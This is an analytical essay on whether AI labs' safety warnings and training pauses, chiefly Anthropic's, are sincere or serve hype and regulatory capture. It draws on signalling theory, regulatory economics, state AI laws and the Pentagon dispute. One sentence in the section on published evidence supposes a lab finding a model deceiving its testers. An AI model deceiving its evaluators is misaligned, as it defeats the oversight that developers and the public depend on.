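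David Sacks attacked the mismatch between what a lab says and what it does. Without naming Anthropic, he listed on X the signs that a lab is trying to get itself "nationalized": it compares its technology to nuclear weapons, threatens half of white-collar jobs, warns that self-improving AI could end humanity, and then decides to "race ahead anyway". A week later, he repeated his older accusation of regulatory capture. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all jumping on the self-improvement "hype train", Scientific American reported.

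Yann LeCun disputes the danger itself. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, October 2026), he again called Amodei "deluded", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are a calculated sales campaign.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that Milton Mueller helped to found, mostly argued that a global pause would fail because every important government and company would have to join, each would have a strong reason to cheat, and nobody could enforce the agreement against a large country. Favaro and Clark had promised research on verification, but the group replied that the hard part is getting rival states to commit, rather than working out what needs to be done. It also asked whether Anthropic was sincere about consulting outsiders, and said it looked forward to an invitation. Favaro and Clark had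 promised to organise discussions in the coming months and publish the results. Whether they did is a modest but useful test, because anyone can check it, unlike their motives.

The economist Francesco Bianchi of Johns Hopkins called it convenient for a market leader to ask to freeze the status quo. In 2023, critics had suspected companies of wanting a pause because they were behind. Critics can find a commercial motive whether a company is ahead or behind, so the motive alone proves little. But Bianchi's point does help explain why Anthropic's offer of a joint pause was easier to make than an offer to pause alone. If rivals refused, Anthropic would lose nothing, and if they accepted, it would stop while it was ahead. A joint pause would still mean losing the revenue from better models, and weaker developers outside the agreement might catch up.

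### The employees' statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* asked for less than Favaro and Clark had. Its one request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. Its signers did not ask any company to slow down, then or later. They wrote only that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone.

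Critics made much the same charges against the statement as against Anthropic's post, including that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. But the signatories were individuals, as The AI Daily Brief stressed, and an employee can want something the employer does not.

Some signers wanted more than the statement requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Schulman's support for voluntary action partly answers the complaint about Washington.

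But the employees who signed were hardly defying their employers. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the need for such tools. Many employees of AI companies also own shares in them, so they gain from the race as their employers do. The 1,386 signatures would be much better evidence of fear if the statement had demanded that the signers' own companies stop training, or if managers had opposed it.

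The signers also had very different amounts of power. An ordinary engineer cannot halt a training run. Short of resigning or refusing some of the work, signing a public statement may be close to the most they can do. Amodei signed the same text, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. As chief executive, Amodei could have stopped Anthropic's training, so signing was a very small part of what he could have done. The engineers' signatures are therefore somewhat better evidence of sincere worry than his, although signing required little sacrifice from them too.

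For the same reason, the number of signers is better evidence of opinion inside the companies than of company policy. The number makes it harder to believe that a few executives invented the alarm for publicity, but it doesn't show that those executives would accept a loss because of that alarm.

### The reply that stopping alone only changes who leads

Those who called for a pause in 2026 said they did not stop on their own because a less careful rival might take the lead. Anthropic had made a version of this argument in February, when it dropped a pledge not to train models without adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

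The argument answers Newport's objection that people who truly feared AI would stop building it, but it isn't evidence that a lab is sincere. An insincere lab would give the same reason for carrying on, because it excuses what the lab was going to do anyway.

How a lab can justify calling for a pause without pausing also depends on its position. The leading lab can say that stopping would hand the lead to someone else, but a lab in third place has no lead to lose. Signers from the smaller companies would have to argue that their stopping would make no difference, which may be true but makes their companies look less important.

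The argument is stronger against a long halt than a short one, even for a leader. OpenAI's two-week pause in August and Anthropic's six-week delay in November went ahead without agreement from their rivals, and neither company seems to have thought it would lose its place. A leading lab that halted alone and published its reasons would also give governments a much stronger prompt to act than a blog post does, and might start the discussion that Favaro and Clark thought a lone pause would not. It's hard to know, because no leading lab has stopped alone for long.

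Anthropic's conditional offer is worth a little more than pure talk, because the company would have to honour it or publicly back out if the conditions were met. Suppose, using invented figures, that a coordinated pause would cost Anthropic $10 billion and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in the next few years. The expected cost of the offer is then $100 million, or about a ten-thousandth of the company's $965 billion valuation in June. And Anthropic said only that "we expect that we would" pause. Favaro and Clark themselves wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They left all three open, so Anthropic could always say that the conditions had not yet been met.

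## The claim that labs want rules that shut out competitors

On the moat reading, labs warn about their products, call for pauses and sometimes pause their own work because they want a law that holds back competitors. Such a law can help a lab for years, much longer than the few weeks that publicity lasts. This reading depends on more conditions than the hype reading does. The law has to burden the lab's competitors more than the lab, and the lab has to gain more from that than it spends on complying. The warning or pause also has to make the law more likely, and the lab has to be acting for that reason. Economists have studied the first two conditions for more than fifty years, and recent state AI laws give some evidence about them.

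### Why a company might want regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation usually exists because the regulated industry wanted it. An influential industry gains more from a rule that keeps newcomers out than from a cash subsidy, which newcomers would enter to share. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had allowed no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The extra profit that a company earns from such a rule is called a regulatory rent. "Regulatory capture" is the usual name for an industry gaining control of the rules or officials that should restrain it.

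Stigler thought this happened "as a rule", which ProMarket calls an overclaim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, in which a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. For example, US drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which large established firms can afford more easily than small innovators can.

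Stigler also found that politics gives small firms more influence than the market does. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8%. So even a rule that an industry wants may give its smaller firms better terms.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how such rules win public support. In 1976 he had joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, where he found that companies were sometimes afraid he would get rid of costly rules that applied to them. His title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition. Yandle thought such alliances succeeded most often when the public was already worried about something, as it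 was about alcohol.

Salop and Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule it must also obey. A dominant company that tries to ruin its competitors with low prices loses money until they give up. If it raises their costs instead, they sell less and it can raise its own price at once, even if none of them closes. Salop and Scheffman's example is a compulsory product standard, which might exclude competitors while costing the dominant company almost nothing. The company gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost.

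Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, worked out how far the price would rise in a competitive market. In the simplest case,

price rise = m / (1 + d/s)

where m is the average increase in marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), weighted by market share, d measures how strongly buyers respond to the price, and s measures how strongly sellers do. Suppose a rule adds $1 per unit to the costs of companies with half the market and nothing to the costs of the rest. Then m is 50 cents, and if d and s are equal, the price rises by 25 cents. The companies that escape the rule gain 25 cents on each unit, and the others lose 75 cents.

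An AI law could have this effect if it required, for example, expensive monitoring of every request a customer sends to a model. But much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed, because a company pays for the audit and the paperwork once, however many customers it has. A fixed cost doesn't change marginal cost, so it raises prices only if it drives some companies out of the market or discourages others from entering.

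### A $20 million compliance bill

Suppose a law required every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on audits and reports. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 40% for one with sales of $50 million, which might have to close.

But the large company has also spent $20 million, which it recovers only if it wins enough new business. If it takes over all of the small company's sales and keeps 40 cents of every dollar as profit (an invented margin), it gains $20 million a year and breaks even. If ten such companies close and it wins all their customers, it gains $200 million, though in practice it would have to share those customers with other large companies.

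The larger benefit would probably come from stopping small companies before they grow. Amodei (2025) said in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. When revenue can grow this fast, a company with $50 million in sales can soon become a serious competitor.

The result reverses if the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The small company then pays nothing and the large one still pays $20 million, which gives the small company a slight advantage. A company that grows from $490 million to $510 million would start owing about 4% of its revenue, which is a burden but not much of a barrier.

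The advantage to large companies also shrinks if the burden grows with a model's capabilities. If each developer had to spend 1% of its training budget on safety tests, a company that trains for $5 billion would pay $50 million, and one that trains for $20 million would pay $200,000. If regulators delay only the most capable models, the leading company suffers most, because customers come to it for those models.

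Some challengers could still be worse off. A new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing would qualify for an exemption based on revenue, but not for one based on computing power.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, limits what companies can do with personal data. Most websites share this data with outside vendors that place their advertisements, host content or count visitors. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

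One week after the law took effect, sites were using about 15% fewer vendors, and small vendors had lost market share to large ones. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of all the vendors' percentage shares, rose 17%, from 146 to 171. The index is close to 0 when there are many tiny companies and 10,000 when there is a monopoly. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration, since concentration among the other vendors fell by 6.2%.

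The effect had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. The researchers put less weight on these later figures because vendor use had been growing for years and the industry was changing in other ways. Regulators also issued few fines in 2018, so strict enforcement might have produced different results. The study counted how many sites used each vendor and had no data on prices, so it is not evidence that Google or Facebook made more money.

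The GDPR is good evidence that a law passed for the public's benefit can help the largest companies, at least for a while, even if they didn't ask for it. But Johnson and colleagues suggest that the websites, which were the vendors' customers, may have preferred large vendors because they faced legal risk themselves and large vendors offered better products or safer compliance. That mechanism has little to do with the $20 million bill.

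An AI law could work the same way if it made hospitals or banks liable for faults in the models they buy. Exempting small developers would then do little to protect them, because buyers worried about liability would still choose a famous lab. A law that puts duties only on the developers of the largest models gives buyers much less reason to switch to a famous lab.

### From Andreessen to the "DMV for AI"

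The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, brought Yandle's phrase into the AI debate. In his version, the Baptists are people who truly believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source models (which anyone can download and run). He adds that anyone paid a salary or given grants to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the US banking reform of 2010, after which the biggest banks grew bigger.

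A month later Andreessen said that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel". His firm declined to say which companies he meant (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). Andreessen invests in start-ups and sat on the board of Meta, which was then giving away its models, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome too. Rejecting the executives' case for regulation solely because of their commercial interest would therefore mean rejecting his case against it for the same reason.

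Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, made a narrower complaint in October 2023. He said that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He objected mainly to licensing AI, and said he supported "thoughtful regulation". Sam Altman had suggested to the US Senate that May that a new agency should license the most capable models, which would be close to the control over entry that Stigler described.

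David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made the charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature" in an essay (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sacks replied that Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

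Amodei answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, was written to exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said Anthropic would be foolish to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. The exemption is a good answer to Sacks. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could want to help start-ups that build apps on Claude and hold back those that train competing models.

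The argument returned in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker and Sacks criticised Amodei on a podcast. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange. Sacks repeated his claim that Anthropic wanted strict rules that only it could easily meet. Amodei replied that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Sacks then warned against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to face long queues for testing and approval while China imposed no such delays.

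This criticism mixes Sacks's fear that the queue would slow every American company with the claim that labs want rules that shut out competitors. A queue that slowed every American company would be bad for Anthropic too. And Google and Microsoft have far more money and lawyers than Anthropic, so they can probably meet a rule that Anthropic can meet easily.

Kahn accepts that large companies comply with rules more easily but notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is of limited use because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Amodei said in August that the cost of computing tends to concentrate economic power in AI. But that cost also weakens the moat argument, because if a competitor already needs billions of dollars for chips, another $20 million for compliance will not keep it out.

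A leading lab would have most reason to fear competition from cheap open-source models. According to Fudan University, Sacks argued in June 2026 that Anthropic's real aim was to suppress them. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for such models while dealing with the specific risks they bring.

### Who the laws bind, and who wanted them

The first American AI safety laws offer little support for the claim that labs want rules that shut out competitors. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* explains that this requirement covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue whose models took enormous amounts of computing to train. Smaller companies are not fully exempt, since any developer that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a basic report on it and tell the state about serious incidents.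 But hardly any company with a small budget can afford to train such a model.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

Anthropic supported both laws, and both bind it. When Amodei defended SB 53, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about fourteen times the law's revenue threshold. The other companies the laws clearly bind are mostly rich ones, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, and these three had already published their own safety frameworks. So complying was fairly cheap for Anthropic, as critics suspected, but also for its main competitors.

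Anthropic's response to an earlier, stricter California bill also fits poorly with the claim that labs want rules that shut out competitors. The bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests for many models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Anthropic gave it only cautious support in August 2024, after helping to change it. Amodei wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that he was not certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and Amodei later said its precise tests would have been too rigid and soon out of date. A company that wanted a barrier to entry might have pushed for the strict version, but a company that wanted to keep its own costs down would also have asked for changes.

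Amodei also said that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", as quoted in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. So the exemption for small companies may partly be a result of the accusation, though that would not make it less useful to the companies it covers.

If SB 53 had offered established companies a valuable moat, several of them would probably have wanted it. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it openly, and OpenAI had reportedly tried to pressure the law's supporters with legal threats. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Newsom not to pass rules that might drive start-ups out of California. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* notes that the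 letter did not name the bill, and quotes OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, who called the letter "filled with misleading garbage" about SB 53.

More of the known election money has also gone to the side that opposes such rules. In August 2025 the political group Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from backers that included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes state AI regulation of this kind, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, so his donation is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI wanted. Federal lobbying reports are even less useful, because companies must disclose what they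 spend and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they take.

All this counts against the idea that the leading labs were working together to shut out everyone else, at least in 2025. It is weaker evidence against the idea that Anthropic alone expected to gain, because Anthropic did spend money and effort on getting rules passed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, among the measures Anthropic supported. Anthropic also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but that is no evidence of a private scheme, since the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

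The labs' positions have also changed since then. By June 2026 OpenAI had published its own plan for federal rules, and Anthropic wanted binding tests for models above a computing threshold, with a government power to block or reverse their release. These proposals would affect competitors more than a duty to publish documents. A company can withdraw a model it sells access to, but it cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. A power to reverse releases could therefore favour Anthropic over open-source developers of any size, although a high threshold would exempt most of them.

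### Bootleggers who are also Baptists

Even if labs clearly had a commercial motive for supporting a safety law, the case for the law would be the same. Alcohol did the same damage on Sundays whether or not bootleggers supported closing the bars. Andreessen grants that the Baptists can be right, and that attacking people's motives doesn't answer their arguments. Critics who call a safety law bad have to show that the danger is small, that the law would do little to reduce it, or that it would cost too much.

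Salop and colleagues also point out that a single regulation can help consumers and raise some producers' profits. They suggest that if a rule could not plausibly raise competitors' costs and bring in extra profit, the pursuit of profit does not explain it. Otherwise, the test does not settle the motive. By this test, SB 53 comes close to clearing Anthropic of trying to shut out start-ups. A licence required of every developer, large or small, would not clear the companies that asked for it, though they might still want it for honest reasons.

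One company can also be both Baptist and bootlegger, as when its safety researchers and its investors support the same bill for different reasons. Its public behaviour will look much the same whichever motive is stronger, except where the two conflict. The best evidence of sincerity would be support for a rule that reduces the danger but burdens the lab more than its competitors. Asking for an exemption for small companies is weaker evidence, because few of the exempted companies were close to competing with Anthropic.

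The claim that a lab wants to shut out competitors explains a training pause less well than it explains a request for a law. Until a law passes, the pause raises the lab's own costs and gives its competitors time to catch up. The pause could benefit the lab only by making the law more likely, and the law would equally protect any large competitor that had kept training.

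## Why a costly halt is harder to fake than a warning

Unlike mere talk, a training pause makes a lab lose time whether or not anyone believes its reasons, so an insincere lab can't copy it without losing time too. Economists call this a costly signal. But the cost makes an act more convincing only under certain conditions, and a pause can set a lab back considerably without meeting them.

### Job applicants and education

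Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what an employer can learn from an applicant's education if education does not make people better at the job. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Education is twice as burdensome for the less productive applicants, counting money, time and effort.

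Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level raises any applicant's wage by 1, but it costs more productive applicants half as much as less productive ones. If it costs the less productive applicants between 1 and 2, they would lose more than they gain, so only the more productive ones reach it and the employer can tell the groups apart. Economists call this a separating outcome. If it costs the less productive applicants less than 1, everyone reaches it and the employer learns nothing, which is called a pooling outcome.

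Education works as a signal in this example because it is easier for the better applicants. Spence pointed out that if it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice, however hard it was. An act can also separate two groups if it is equally hard for both but the reward is worth more to one. Spence added that applicants need not think of themselves as signalling. A lab that stops training because it is frightened, with no thought of its reputation, also gives outsiders information.

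### A pause in numbers

A sincere lab and a cynical lab lose the same revenue and the same ground to competitors when they pause. But only the sincere lab thinks that carrying on is dangerous, so only that lab sees a benefit in each week it stops.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that each week of a pause costs any lab 1, and that being believed is worth 6, because it brings trust from customers, recruits and officials. A sincere lab values each week of avoided danger at 0.8, so its net cost is only 0.2 a week. After a pause of n weeks that people believe, the labs' gains are

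cynical lab: 6 − n

sincere lab: 6 − 0.2n

In this invented example, a cynical lab gains only from pauses shorter than six weeks, while a sincere lab gains from pauses of up to 30 weeks. If the public believes only labs that stop for at least 10 weeks, a sincere lab will pause and come out 4 units ahead. A cynical lab won't, because it would end up 4 units behind. If three weeks were enough, both would pause and the public couldn't tell them apart. The cynical lab's limit matches the six weeks that Anthropic announced in November only by coincidence.

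Any required pause between 6 and 30 weeks would separate the two labs equally well. If the requirement rose from 10 weeks to 25, the sincere lab would lose another 3 units, and the public would have no more evidence of its sincerity. There may still be good safety reasons to want a longer pause.

The example depends heavily on the 0.8. A lab that valued each week of avoided danger at more than 1 would pause even if nobody were watching. A lab that feared AI just as much might put no value on pausing alone if it expected a less careful rival to take over, and would then make the same choices as a cynical lab.

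The other two numbers can also vary in ways that make a pause a less reliable signal. A very rich lab might bear a lost week more easily than a poor one, in which case a long pause is better evidence of wealth than of fear. The weekly cost could be close to zero for a lab whose new model had failed anyway, and being believed could be worth far more than 6 if it led to a law that burdened competitors.

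Mistakes about labs are also harder to correct than mistakes about job applicants. In Spence's model, an employer finds out how productive people are after hiring them and adjusts the wages it offers to the next group. The public rarely gets such clear feedback about a lab's motives, so it could go on for years trusting pauses that are too short or dismissing ones that are long enough.

### How far a pause should change someone's mind

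Outsiders don't know how much a particular lab gains from being believed, so a real pause can only change their estimate of how likely the lab is to be sincere. The size of that change depends on how often sincere labs pause compared with cynical ones.

Someone who thinks a given lab has a 20% chance of being sincere would expect 20 sincere labs out of 100. Suppose half of the sincere labs pause, and cynical labs pause at half that rate. Then 10 sincere labs and 20 cynical ones pause, so a pausing lab has a 33% chance of being sincere. If cynical labs pause only a tenth as often as sincere ones, 10 sincere labs and 4 cynical ones pause, and the chance rises to 71%.

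A warning is much weaker evidence than a halt. If cynical labs issue warnings 90% as often as sincere labs do, a warning raises the same person's confidence that the lab is sincere from 20% to only 22%.

The length of the pause affects these ratios. Suppose the value of being believed is spread evenly from 0 to 12 across cynical labs. Half of them would gain by faking a six-week pause, but only a tenth would gain by faking one of just under eleven weeks. If every sincere lab would accept either length, our observer should put the chance that a lab is sincere at 33% after the six-week pause and 71% after the longer one.

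People who start with different views of a lab's sincerity will still disagree after a pause. If insincere labs pause a tenth as often as sincere ones, someone who initially gave the lab a 5% chance of being sincere would raise that to only 34%, and could reasonably still think the lab was probably insincere.

Outsiders usually learn less from a lab's decision to keep training than they would from a pause, because pauses are rare. If outsiders initially see a 20% chance that a lab is sincere, and 10% of sincere labs and 1% of cynical labs pause, then a pause raises their estimate to 71%, while continued training lowers it only to about 19%.

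### Four ways of paying

Political scientists have used Spence's idea to study how governments convince each other that they mean what they say. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can do this. The leader can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie hands, by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that mobilising troops does both, because it also improves the chance of winning a war. Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model but sometimes can in Slantchev's.

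Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more. The sender incurs instalment costs later, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. The sender incurs reducible costs at the start, but can recover some of their value by following through. For example, someone who packs a suitcase before threatening to move out will have less to do if they leave.

In December 2017, Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

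| Kind of cost | What it might be in a safety pause | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Training time already lost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Embarrassment if the lab restarts early | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Training time the lab has yet to lose | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Safety work that pays off if the lab uses it | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

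For every kind of signal except reducible costs, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than one with no cost. Ratings at cost 2 were slightly lower, though the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Quek links this to Fearon's idea that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender isn't willing to send a bigger one. Some people who thought Anthropic's November delay was too short reacted similarly. But the participants were judging an imaginary country's threat of war, and people may judge a company's motives differently.

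A lab loses almost nothing on the day it announces a pause. Nearly all the cost comes in instalments, which the lab can end by resuming training. Quek's participants seem to have discounted instalment costs, since even high ones were not clearly more convincing than a free threat. As the weeks pass, though, instalments become sunk costs that the lab can't recover, so a pause is better evidence when it ends than when it begins.

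Quek suggests that a sender who could stop paying instalments may need to tie its hands as well. A lab can do this by saying publicly how long it will pause, or what has to happen before it restarts. Anthropic's safety policy, which it has revised several times, was partly meant to work this way. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the February 2026 revision, explains that the original idea required only that companies work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had set themselves, not that they make ironclad commitments.

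The embarrassment was not enough to stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge about adequate safeguards in that same revision. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, almost all mainstream coverage described this as walking back its core safety promises, and some observers concluded that labs' commitments were worth nothing. Anthropic's next promise to stay paused will probably constrain it less, because fewer people will expect it to keep the promise.

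Reducible costs are harder to find in a pause. A lab might spend the pause building tools to check a model's alignment, which would be worth most to a lab that intended to act on the results. Better protection for model weights is a weaker example, because a cynical lab also wants to stop thieves from copying its product.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two problems with governments using these signals to reassure each other about advanced AI. An insincere government may accept very large sacrifices if it expects enormous power later, and a sincere one may change its mind once it has that power. Both problems also apply to companies. If being trusted might help a lab dominate the industry, a pause of a few months would be a small sacrifice. A lab that paused sincerely under its founders might behave differently under new managers or pressure from shareholders.

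### Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022 and 2023

In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four kinds of cost to AI. In one of its cases, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, which it had trained by the middle of 2022 but did not release until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

CSET's researchers read the delay as a costly signal. They thought Anthropic had accepted instalment costs, in potential revenue, to avoid the kind of rush that ChatGPT then set off. They found this more convincing than OpenAI's publication of a system card for GPT-4. One of the researchers, Helen Toner, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman objected to the comparison shortly before the board dismissed him that November.

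The delay probably cost Anthropic a great deal. But the delay shows only how much Anthropic was willing to lose, which depends on what it expected at the time. In the summer of 2022, hardly anyone knew that a chatbot could attract a hundred million users within months, and ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI. If Anthropic expected to lose a modest amount of business, the delay is evidence that it was willing to lose that much, even if it actually lost far more.

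The signal also reached almost no one during Anthropic's delay. The company explained its decision publicly in March 2023, when the delay was ending. Publicity is therefore an unlikely motive, and a company that gives something up in private may well be more sincere than one that does so at a press conference. But the late explanation also meant that outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's own account of why it had waited.

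Forum users have also objected that the delay may not have slowed the race. One suspected, with only about 30% confidence, that hearing about Claude or seeing a demonstration had encouraged people at OpenAI to build ChatGPT. If so, the delay did less good than Anthropic hoped, but the company could still have been sincere.

Later events make the delay weaker evidence about Anthropic today. Some people had understood from the company that it would avoid releasing models that advanced the frontier, and felt misled when it released Claude 3 in March 2024. Others said they had never heard of such a policy. Either way, Anthropic stopped accepting the commercial loss of such a delay once it had a competitive product on sale. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that not every signal is intentional.

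### An imaginary pause with no stated reason

At the start of April 2026, a LessWrong user posted a fictional news article in which Anthropic stops training new models indefinitely but keeps selling the existing ones. Analysts in the story guess that the company has lost 50 to 70% of its value, or as much as $250 billion. Other AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in two days. Five governments call for emergency negotiations, and politicians who had ignored warnings about AI begin to take them seriously.

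The story is useful because its pause is so expensive. One of its fictional analysts says that resuming the following week wouldn't undo the damage to Anthropic, so much of the cost is sunk almost immediately. Such a loss would be very hard to explain as advertising. Even so, another character calls the pause a clever attempt at regulatory capture.

Several readers didn't believe the world's reaction, mainly because the imaginary Anthropic offers no evidence beyond its statement that its safety techniques are not yet adequate for its newest models. One commenter argued that if people respond to a pause by asking why it happened, the company has failed. The commenter compared the company with OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" but never published enough evidence to persuade people. Another reader said that such a pause would make Anthropic look irrational.

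The author replied that the story was about how the world would react to a pause, not a prediction of how Anthropic would behave, and thought that a company as secretive as Anthropic might say very little. Even so, the readers' objection points to a limit of costly signals. A huge loss makes it likely that a company believes something strongly, but outsiders may not know what it believes or whether it has good reasons. They might blame the pause on poor judgment, a quarrel among the managers or a problem the company is hiding.

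Published evidence would help with this and can also be a signal in its own right. A lab that has found a model deceiving its testers can publish the results fairly easily, while one that has found nothing would have to invent them and persuade its researchers to keep quiet.

Anthropic's real delay in November was partway between the story and what its readers wanted, because Amodei explained his reasons at length but had no specific incident to cite.

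### When a principled loss brings in customers

This argument assumes that a pause hurts the lab. Anthropic's critics, and some of its admirers, doubt that the company loses much when it acts on principle, and their best example is its dispute with the Pentagon.

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei to accept "all lawful uses" by February 27, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on February 26. After Hegseth threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, it said that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Hegseth applied the label on March 3. Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* explains that the label is usually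 for companies from unfriendly countries, such as China's Huawei.

The direct loss was small. The Pentagon ended a $200 million contract with Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*, which puts the company's value at $380 billion. The contract was worth about 0.05% of that. Patell and Guest describe the $200 million as a ceiling, so Anthropic might never have received all of it.

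The indirect loss is harder to judge, partly because Anthropic has described it in different ways. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei assured customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was saying the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before its share listing. Both statements could be true if a few very large customers left. But Anthropic had a reason to play down the damage when reassuring customers and to stress it when suing the government.

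Anthropic also made gains. On February 28, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from close to $20 billion in early March to $30 billion in April. The dispute can't explain most of that growth, because revenue was already rising fast and much of it came from the company's coding tool. Still, Anthropic may well have ended up better off for refusing.

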